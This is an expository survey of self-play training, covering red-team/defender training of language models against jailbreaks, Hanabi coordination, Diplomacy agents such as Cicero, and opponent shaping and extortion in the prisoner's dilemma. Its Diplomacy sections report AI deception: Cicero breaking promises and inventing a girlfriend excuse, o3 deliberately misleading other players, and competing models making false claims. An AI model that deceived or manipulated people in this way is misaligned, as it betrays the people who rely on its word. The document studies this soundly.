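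| Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and relevant | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gets the same reward for gibberish as for a harmful answer. Self-RedTeam partly avoids this problem because its attacker gets a higher reward for a harmful answer than for a harmless one that isn't a refusal. But with AdvGame's change, the attacker no longer looks for the defender's worst outcome, so the theoretical zero-sum argument for safety doesn't apply.

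AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is not a safe defender. Its judge compares two answers and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each answer. Training penalizes both models for moving away from their starting policies.

Paulus and colleagues show that the game has a single equilibrium with this penalty. The defender's policy at that equilibrium has the same form as the quantal response equilibria used for Stratego. With their penalty weight of 0.1, if the judge prefers one answer to another 73 per cent of the time, training makes the preferred answer about 22,000 times more likely, relative to the other, than it was at the start. Training can make harmful answers very rare but not impossible.

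The proof treats the defender's best answer as independent of the attacker's policy. But it defines the defender's policy as if the defender could see the original request and whether it was harmful. In training, the defender sees only the rewritten request, and the same words could have a harmful or harmless purpose. The best answer therefore depends on how often the attacker uses those words for each purpose, just as the decision to call in Kuhn poker depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

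Paulus and colleagues compared both methods on two models. The table's harmful-answer rates are for disguised WildJailbreak requests and PAIR attacks. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model failed to answer.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmful answers, PAIR (%) | Harmless requests not answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
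| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 37.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 58.6 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 23.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 6.4 | 9.1 | 30.1 |

AdvGame produced the fewest harmful answers, but its Llama model failed to answer almost a third of these harmless requests. On another test of harmless requests, the same model answered 88.0 per cent, slightly more than the original model's 84.4, so over-refusal depends heavily on the test. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama also need caution, because Paulus and colleagues trained that version themselves and it refused far more often than the one Liu, Jiang and colleagues reported.

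AdvGame trains models against an attacker that writes only readable text, and its defence was weaker against a method that searches for strings of characters with no obvious meaning. That method succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time against Qwen trained with AdvGame, compared with 23.4 per cent for Qwen trained with Self-RedTeam.

Other experiments with Qwen suggest that the contest explains only part of AdvGame's improvement. When the attacker did not learn to attack better, harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent. They rose to 30.8 per cent when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 49.5 per cent when the training data came from the latest models instead of a moving average of recent ones. None of these experiments changed the payoffs alone. A version trained with GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues describe as the closest to Self-RedTeam, gave harmful answers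 22.3 per cent of the time. It combined the new payoffs with separate models, so this result does not show how much the payoffs contributed.

### Behaviour outside the game

Better mathematics scores show that a model has become more capable, but not whether training to win has made it more deceptive or less cooperative. The published tests of SPIRAL, Stratagem and GameSmith cover reasoning, knowledge, programming and other games, but do not compare how honest the models are with users before and after training.

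Self-RedTeam provides some indirect evidence that behaviour learned as an attacker does not necessarily carry over into the assistant role. Its model learned to write attacks, yet when tested as an ordinary assistant, it gave fewer harmful answers than before.

Qwen2.5-14B also did worse on a test of general conversation after self-play. Its win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent, and adding ordinary conversations to the training restored it to 38.1. Competition was probably not the cause, because the win rate of a defender trained on fixed attacks fell almost as far, to 22.5 per cent, while self-play without written reasoning left the rate at 37.7.

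SPIRAL's model also got better at Truth and Deception, a game it had not trained on, in which one player tries to mislead the other. Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6 to 84.0 per cent. The instruction-tuned model without game training won 75.5 per cent of its games, so much of the rise may reflect general ability. Skill in a game that permits deception does not show that a model would deceive a user.

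In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied deception more directly by training language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive but also made more deceptive or false claims. This is evidence that competition can reward dishonesty when an audience decides who wins. But the false claims appeared in the sales pitches, campaign messages and posts that the models were trained to write, so the experiment does not show that a model trained to win at poker would become less honest in other tasks.

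In the game Simple Negotiation, SPIRAL rewards a model for doing better than the other negotiator, even when both could gain from a trade. Researchers could test whether the trained model later turns down deals that would benefit both sides, or misleads the other side about what it wants. They would also need a control model trained on the same negotiations but rewarded for the two players' combined gain, to tell whether any change came from the competition or from more practice at negotiating.

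## Hanabi and Diplomacy, where partners are not copies

Misreading a move hurts both players in a cooperative game, whereas in poker and Go it helps the opponent. An agent trained by self-play has played only with copies of itself, which interpret every move as it would. Researchers have studied how such agents do with other partners mainly in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, and in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven rivals need allies to make progress.

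### How private conventions arise

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The cards have five colours and ranks from 1 to 5, and each player can see everyone's hand except their own. The players build one stack per colour in rank order, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint from a limited supply. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand. The game ends early after three misplayed cards.

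Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so good teams give them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. This works well if the partner knows that meaning.

A smaller game shows how such codes arise. Suppose one player can see whether the partner's only card should be played or discarded, with both equally likely. That player can say "red" or "blue", words that have nothing to do with the card. The pair scores 1 if the partner makes the right choice and 0 otherwise. At the start of self-play, both agents act at random. By chance, the speaker says "red" slightly more often when the card should be played, so the listener scores slightly more by playing after hearing "red". The speaker then scores more by saying "red" for such cards more consistently, and the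 chance association develops into a fixed code.

Another run of the same training process may produce the opposite code. Each agent scores 1 with its own copies. When agents from separate runs play together, half of the pairs share a code and score 1. In the other half, the listener is always wrong and the pair scores 0. The average is 0.5, the same as if the listener ignored the signal and guessed.

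### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues measured this effect in two-player Hanabi in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They trained 12 networks with each of four methods, using four network designs with three random starting points each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The first method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), was the best form of self-play for Hanabi at the time.

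| Training method | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but were almost useless when paired with different SAD agents. In one pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

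As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play, which makes arbitrary codes useless during training. Let J be the expected score of a pair of policies, and let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping "red" and "blue" in the small game. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all these relabellings, so each agent trains with partners that may have swapped the labels.

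In the small game, any code then averages 0.5. Suppose the speaker can also show the partner the card, which lowers the score by 0.2. Self-play will not learn to do this, because a code scores 1 and showing the card scores 0.8. Other-Play will, because 0.8 is better than 0.5, and two agents from separate runs will also score 0.8 together. Hu and colleagues make the same point with a game in which two strangers choose among ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who each choose at random among the nine match once in nine attempts on average and so average 0.11. Both should therefore pull the tenth lever, which self-play never selects.

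In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the five colours, which can be rearranged in 120 ways. Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each agent in every training game, so one agent's blue might be the other's green. A rule such as "blue means play your first card" then fails, but the literal information in a hint remains correct however the colours are shuffled.

This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. Training each network to also predict which of its own cards could be played or discarded helped more. That change alone raised cross-play to 17.65, probably because the agents relied more on what hints literally revealed. The two changes together raised it to 22.07.

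Other-Play can't remove a code that treats all colours alike. One of its agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", so it did badly with most partners. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out are computationally hard to find in general. They trained a series of agents in which the lowest acts at random, and so has no code to pass on, and each of the others learns to play well with the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this and never got above 2.5 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the levels at the same time.

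Muglich, Forkel and colleagues let agents find the relabellings themselves in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025). Their method searches for transformations that leave the expected score of good policies unchanged, even if the game's rules are not exactly symmetrical. Agents trained with 11 of these transformations learned policies that did well in cross-play.

All these results rely on cross-play between runs of one team's code, though the aim is for agents from different developers to work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this shortcut is misleading. They trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game, using 22 variants of the code that differed in such details as network type and learning-rate schedule. After they discarded 11 variants that played poorly even with their own copies, agents averaged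 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different variants. The shortcut seems sound for Other-Play in this game, but one team wrote all the variants, and both partners always used Other-Play, unlike a human partner.

### Records among copies, and tests with people

Self-play scores in Hanabi have kept rising. Sokota and colleagues applied the method behind their Stratego program, Ataraxos, to the game and set records for every number of players.

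| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

Ataraxos filled every seat in these games, so the records show how well it plays with copies of itself. As in Stratego, its search assumes that the other players act as it would, so its guesses about its own hidden cards could be wrong when it plays with an unfamiliar partner.

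It might still do better in cross-play than SAD did. Its Hanabi training includes a bonus for randomness, and Wolski and colleagues cite Forkel and colleagues (2025), who found that the size of this bonus affects how well separately trained agents cooperate. The self-play scores aren't enough to tell, because SAD's agents also scored 24 with their copies.

Tests with people show that good cross-play does not guarantee good play with humans. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They chose a self-play agent that averaged 20.99 points with others trained in the same way from different starting points. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85 per cent of its games ended early because of three mistakes. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75, and 45 per cent of its games ended early. It scored higher than the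 self-play agent on 15 of the 20 deals and tied on two. The players were not experts, and a single game gave them little chance to learn each agent's habits.

Human players also have conventions, and many on the website hanab.live follow a shared set called the H-group conventions. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, released 1,858 two-player games from the site, in which people averaged 23.37 points. Those players also do well by relying on conventions, but theirs are public, so a newcomer can learn them.

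Tests with live players are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built simulated players. They trained networks to imitate more than 147,000 human games, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for moving away from the imitation. Anyone who enters the challenge can train on 3,079 of the human games and must register before testing an agent in 1,000 games with the simulated players. The organisers keep the simulated players on their own server so that nobody can train against them. The first entrants included several methods designed for unfamiliar partners and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers conclude that existing methods still have great difficulty. A high score would show that an agent can work with players who follow the H-group conventions, but it might not work as well with people who play differently.

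### Why self-play fails in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe before the First World War. A player wins by controlling a majority of the supply centres. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended area needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, but their promises aren't binding. Then everyone reveals their orders at once. In no-press Diplomacy, the players can't send messages and have to show their intentions through their moves.

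Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, and self-play is not guaranteed to find a policy that does well in it. Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and colleagues at Facebook showed this in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) with DORA, an agent trained without any human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced a strategy that did not fit with those of agents trained on human data. A peaceful move or an offer of support is useful only if the other player recognises it and responds, and DORA, much like the Hanabi agents, had learned its own ways of signalling and responding.

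Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after learning only from self-play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this worked because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

### Staying close to human play

A program could simply imitate people, but it would then copy their mistakes and play no better than they do. The Facebook group, by then part of Meta, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. A network first learns from human games to predict how likely a person is to choose each action. This prediction is called the anchor policy, τ. The method then assumes that each player i chooses a policy π that maximises

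u(π, others' policies) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The first term is the player's expected payoff. The second is the same kind of penalty as in Stratego, except that the reference policy now comes from people, and λ sets its size. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Each player's payoffs depend on what the others do, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results. These averages converge to an equilibrium of the game with penalties.

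If people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, and B's expected payoff is higher by 0.1, piKL with λ = 1 chooses B 11 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 23 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.02, 94 per cent. If the moves have equal payoffs, piKL keeps the human proportions whatever the value of λ. This solves the problem of conventions, because when several codes would work equally well, the agent uses the one that people use.

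Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used this method to train Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their version draws λ from a range of values instead of using a single one, so it can represent both players who stick closely to habit and players who calculate more. Two Diplodocus agents played in a 200-game tournament without messages, with 62 human participants from beginners to experts. Both agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, which also accounts for opponents' strength.

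The same idea worked with real partners in Hanabi. The usual way to prepare an agent for people is to imitate human players and then train a best response to the imitation. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that the best response tends to exploit quirks of the imitation, for example by making odd moves that happen to improve the imitation's play but would only confuse a person. The imitation is also too weak. Their imitation model averaged 19.72 points when playing with itself, and adding piKL search raised this to between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on λ.

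They then trained a best response with the piKL penalty and used search during play to avoid serious mistakes. With a varied group of people it had never met, this agent scored higher than human experts did in the same position. Experts who played repeatedly with both this agent and one trained in the usual way also scored higher with this agent. These results are better evidence of cooperation with people than any self-play score, although the agent needed a large collection of human games.

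### How Cicero planned and wrote

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including the messages players exchange. It combined piKL with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The data came from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total.

Cicero first predicted what each player would do. Its anchor policy used both the conversation and the board, so if England agreed to withdraw a fleet, the predicted probability of a withdrawal rose. Then piKL adjusted the prediction according to what England would gain, which let Cicero allow for cases where England would benefit from breaking the agreement, without a separate lie detector.

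Cicero then chose the action with the highest expected payoff under these predictions, after subtracting a small penalty for unusual moves. Its own λ was only 0.003, so a move that people choose a tenth as often as another needed 0.007 more expected payoff to be preferred. Cicero thus predicted that others would play much like people, but its own moves could depart further from human play.

The plan controlled the messages through an "intent", a list of actions for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. For itself, Cicero listed the action it currently planned to take that turn. For the other player, it listed whichever of that player's likely actions would help Cicero most. The language model then wrote a message to fit the intent. For example, if the intent was for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the message might ask Italy for that support.

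To train the language model to do this, the researchers had to label each human message with an intent. The moves people made were unreliable labels, because people lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a second model on games in which players seemed to have been truthful, and used it to infer the moves each message implied. In a small test, these intents matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

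Several filters then checked each message. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and caught 83 per cent of it in a test. Another filter removed messages that made the intended actions seem less likely. A third filter estimated how the other players would respond and blocked messages that would lower Cicero's expected payoff, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn.

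Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points in a game, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so every point Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. An equal share would be 14.3 per cent, and Cicero averaged about 1.8 times that.

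The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, so players had little time to plan in detail or notice strange messages. The website tells its users that it has taken part in AI research, but nobody told the opponents in these games that they were facing a program. One player voiced a suspicion after a game, and the others gave no sign that they had noticed.

### Was Cicero honest?

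Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and they argue this from its design. Cicero based its messages on the action it planned to take. They say this choice maximised its honesty, even though it risked giving away useful information.

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in their survey *AI Deception*. They examined records of Cicero's games and reported premeditated deception, broken agreements and plain falsehoods. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, after a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

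Much of the dispute is about when a message has to be true. A player who promises not to attack while planning to attack is lying, but one who means the promise and breaks it after getting a better offer has not lied. Cicero's design works only against lying, though the partner loses the same territory in both cases.

Cicero's messages did not always match its plan. Experts judged messages written for 126 situations, before any filtering, and found 93 per cent consistent with the plan. In a separate test, the filter for contradictions caught 65 per cent of them and removed 24 per cent of all messages. Together, these figures suggest that about 3 per cent of the messages Cicero sent contradicted its plan at the time. The estimate is rough because it combines two small tests.

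Nothing in Cicero's design made it keep promises. Suppose it truthfully tells Italy that it does not plan to attack, and Austria then offers to support an attack on Italy. Cicero recalculates, and attacking may now be its best move. The third filter would probably block a warning to Italy, because the warning would lower the expected value of the attack. Cicero also evaluated future positions from the board alone and, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, did not model how its messages would affect its relations with other players over a whole game. The planner therefore gave little weight to the distrust that a broken promise would cause later.

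Some messages were not based on any plan. The model that imitated people supplied the intent's actions for later turns, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might promise in that position. The story about the girlfriend did not concern a move, so it could not contradict a plan.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after it had agreed on the attack with Germany. The order of events supports them. It's less clear whether Cicero planned to deceive England. Its planner chose moves and predicted replies, but it did not choose a false belief to create in England. The promise could have come from the language model's imitation of human allies, or it could have been a contradiction that the filter missed. The effect on England is the same either way, but the cause matters to a developer, because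 better filters would reduce contradictions without stopping the planner from dropping promises.

Individual cases can't show how often Cicero deceived people. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan, Feng Gu and colleagues studied this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. They used a formal notation for the meaning of messages to separate talk about moves from other conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than they were. The researchers conclude that it won through strategy.

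This is compatible with the cases Park and colleagues found, because an agent can deceive less often than people do and still deceive. It counts against the idea that Cicero owed its success to lying. But Diplomacy players expect to be lied to and lie themselves, so deceiving less than they do would be a low standard for an agent that negotiates for a customer.

### Language models at the same table

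Cicero needed years of human games from a single website, but by 2025 general language models could play without them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), by Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and colleagues, presents a system that describes the board in text and lets any language model play and exchange messages with other players. A 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish games without special training, and larger models generally played better.

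Duffy's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an article in the online publication Every, reported that OpenAI's o3 was the most successful player and the most deceptive. The models kept private diaries, and o3 wrote in one entry that it had deliberately misled Germany before attacking. In another game, o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and later eliminated Claude.

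The diary entry makes this a clearer case of lying than most of Cicero's, because o3 had written down a plan that its messages concealed. But these are striking episodes from a small number of games, and they don't show how often the models deceive. The models also knew they were playing Diplomacy, where deception is legal and often rewarded. All the models that took part have since been replaced by newer ones, which may behave differently.

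Training on the game still helps with choosing moves. In *DipLLM* (2025), Kaixuan Xu, Jiajun Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to approximate an equilibrium policy for Diplomacy without messages. They report that it played better than Cicero's strategy after training on 1.5 per cent as much data. They tested it against other programs, so the results don't show whether people would find it a good ally.

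Other researchers have used Diplomacy agents to protect people from deception. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan and colleagues extracted the deal each message proposed and used an agent's estimates of future payoffs to calculate what each side would gain from it. An offer is suspicious if it looks generous but leaves the recipient open to attack. When they combined these calculations with features of the text, most of the messages the method flagged were real deceptions by human players. By contrast, a language model that judged the messages directly also flagged many honest ones.

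## Learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In Diplomacy it is hard to tell why an agent kept or broke a promise, because planning, negotiation and imitation of people all affect its play. The repeated prisoner's dilemma reduces a mixed-motive game to one choice per round, and a computer can calculate the payoffs of simple policies exactly. Patient players can sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, but constant defection is also an equilibrium. Whether two learning agents end up cooperating or defecting depends largely on whether and how each accounts for the other's learning.

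### Why independent learners defect

Most of the experiments use the same version of the game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation gets each player 1 point, and mutual defection gets each 0. If only one player defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Some papers subtract 2 from every payoff, which doesn't change the best choices, so this section gives all scores from this game on the first scale.

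Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of independent learners on this game with a discount factor of 0.96. Each policy consisted of five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Because the policies were so small, the researchers could calculate the gradient of each player's return exactly, without sampling noise. At the end of 50 training runs, the learners averaged 0.02 per round, almost exactly what constant defection earns.

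A short calculation explains the drift towards defection. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and q after the player defects. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(p − q), or 1.92(p − q) after discounting. Cooperating is therefore better only if p exceeds q by more than 0.52. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap is that large only about 11 per cent of the time. An untrained opponent rarely reciprocates enough, so the learner moves towards defection. The opponent is learning in the same way and cooperates less after either move, which closes the gap between p and q and removes any remaining reason to cooperate.

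Independent learners with small, 32-unit recurrent networks also learned to defect in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for taking a coin of either colour, but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. The learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately, so each averaged 0 points.

Independent learning can lead to cooperation in some social dilemmas. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed learners that receive a bonus for randomness. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players' actions also change the environment, and cooperation helps to keep it prosperous. A moderate bonus weakens strong preferences for defection, which preserves the good environment and makes cooperation more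 valuable to patient agents. With the right amount of randomness, all starting points can lead to cooperation. This result depends on the changing environment. In a game with a single state and no memory of past moves, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the bonus could reduce defection but never make it less likely than cooperation.

### Dilemmas in larger worlds

Outside a two-action game, cooperating usually takes a sequence of actions. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore classify whole policies as cooperative or defecting. They play policies from the two sets against each other and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table meets two conditions. First, mutual cooperation must give a higher return than mutual defection, being exploited,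 or taking turns exploiting each other. Second, there must be a reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator gives a higher return than cooperating with it), fear (mutual defection gives a higher return than being exploited), or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Removing the other agent earns no reward in itself, but it leaves more apples for the attacker. Each agent was an independent Q-learner with a small network. After 40 million steps, agents used the beam often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time. They used it less often if apples were plentiful or removal was brief, and attacking therefore gained little.

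In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one of them catches it. Leibo and colleagues found that Wolfpack's payoff table was also a prisoner's dilemma. Yet DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* reports that agents with more capacity for complex strategies were more aggressive in Gathering, where the hard skill to learn was hitting a rival, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where it was hunting together. A two-by-two table leaves out this difference in what is hard to learn, which is a reason for caution about results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma alone.

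### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues developed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) to counter defection. It was an early form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions or updates to influence what another agent learns.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the two players' policy parameters, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. An independent learner follows the gradient of V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if θ² were fixed. LOLA instead assumes that the opponent is about to take one ordinary learning step,

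Δθ² = η · ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ², and η is the opponent's step size. The LOLA agent then maximises its return after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). For a small step this is approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The opponent's step depends on θ¹, because its rewards depend on how the first player behaves. Differentiating through the step with respect to θ¹, while treating the factor ∇₂V¹ as fixed, gives the LOLA update

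Δθ¹ = δ · ∇₁V¹ + δη · (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is the independent learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how the first player's return changes with the opponent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how the first player's policy changes the direction in which the opponent learns.

A simplified case shows how this produces reciprocity. Let player 2 cooperate with a constant probability c, and let player 1 cooperate with probability p after player 2 cooperates and q after it defects. Without discounting, their average payoffs are

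V¹ = 2c − [pc + q(1 − c)]

V² = 2[pc + q(1 − c)] − c

Suppose c, p and q all start at 0.5. The ordinary gradient for player 1 is −0.5 for both p and q, so an independent learner would cooperate less whatever player 2 did. But player 2's gradient is 2(p − q) − 1, which player 1 can increase by raising p or lowering q. Player 1 also gains 2 per unit increase in c. With η = 0.2, LOLA's extra term is therefore 0.2 × 2 × 2 = 0.8 for p and −0.8 for q. The total gradient is 0.3 for p and −1.3 for q, so player 1 begins to reward cooperation and punish defection, as tit-for-tat does.

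In the full game, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 per round and, by Foerster and colleagues' measure, played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they still averaged 0.83. LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where agents with direct access to each other's parameters collected about 80 per cent of their coins in their own colour. When they had to infer the other's policy from its moves, the share fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from collecting coins of either colour indiscriminately.

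### The assumption of a naive opponent

LOLA assumes that its opponent is an independent learner that doesn't look ahead, which Foerster and colleagues call a naive learner. This assumption is false for both agents when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) introduces a version without this inconsistency. It describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

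This can go badly in the game of chicken. In one version, two drivers lose 100 each if neither swerves. A LOLA agent tends to go straight so that its opponent learns to swerve. This works against most learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, which means that they crashed about 86 per cent of the time. *LOQA* (2024) surveys several later attempts to repair LOLA. One blends it with a more stable look-ahead method that has strong convergence guarantees.

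Another response is to assume that the opponent also uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order agent that does this by differentiating through a LOLA step instead of a naive one. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned 0.83 against a LOLA agent, while an ordinary LOLA agent in its place would have earned 0.96. They took this to suggest that LOLA might be stable against exploitation by gradient methods, but warned that an attacker searching more widely might still exploit it. Five years later, an attacker of that kind succeeded.

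### How one player can extort another

The attack is related to a result from Press and Dyson (2012), who showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores. The opponent can change both scores but not the relation.

This example uses the payoffs from the introduction. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The extortioner uses the policy in the second column, where CD means that it cooperated and the opponent defected. The extortioner's payoff in a round is x, and the opponent's is y.

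| Previous round | Probability of cooperating | Probability minus 1 if it cooperated, minus 0 if it defected | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. In a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. The fourth column is always 26 times the third, so it also averages zero. The extortioner's average payoff therefore exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does, however the opponent plays.

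The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much, so its best response is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, the only rate at which it switches to defection as often as it switches back. It earns an average of 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, per round, while the opponent earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The opponent gets less than 3, but more than the 1 it would get by refusing to cooperate.

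Extortion guarantees a larger share of the gains, but the gains may be zero. Against constant defection, the extortioner also ends up with 1. Tit-for-tat can't be extorted, because in a long game it always earns the same average as its opponent, so the extortioner's gains can be three times as large only if both players gain nothing. Two extortioners end up defecting constantly against each other, as the mathematics website The Aperiodical pointed out in its report on the discovery.

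Extortion therefore depends on an opponent that adapts. An opponent that understands the situation could refuse, which lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round but the extortioner's by 2.73, and so might force a fairer policy. A learner that simply follows its own rewards gives in, and people often do too. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer strategies. More than half of the extortionate computer players ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the games were long enough and the volunteers knew they were playing a computer.

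### Shaping an opponent over many updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presents M-FOS, a method that treats shaping as a game of its own, called a meta-game. In each step of the meta-game, the agent chooses a policy for an entire repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent plays against that policy and updates its own. The agent then observes both policies and chooses its next one. Its return is the sum of its rewards over 100 opponent updates, so it can accept low rewards early on to change the opponent's policy in ways that bring higher rewards later. LOLA, by contrast, considers only the opponent's next update.

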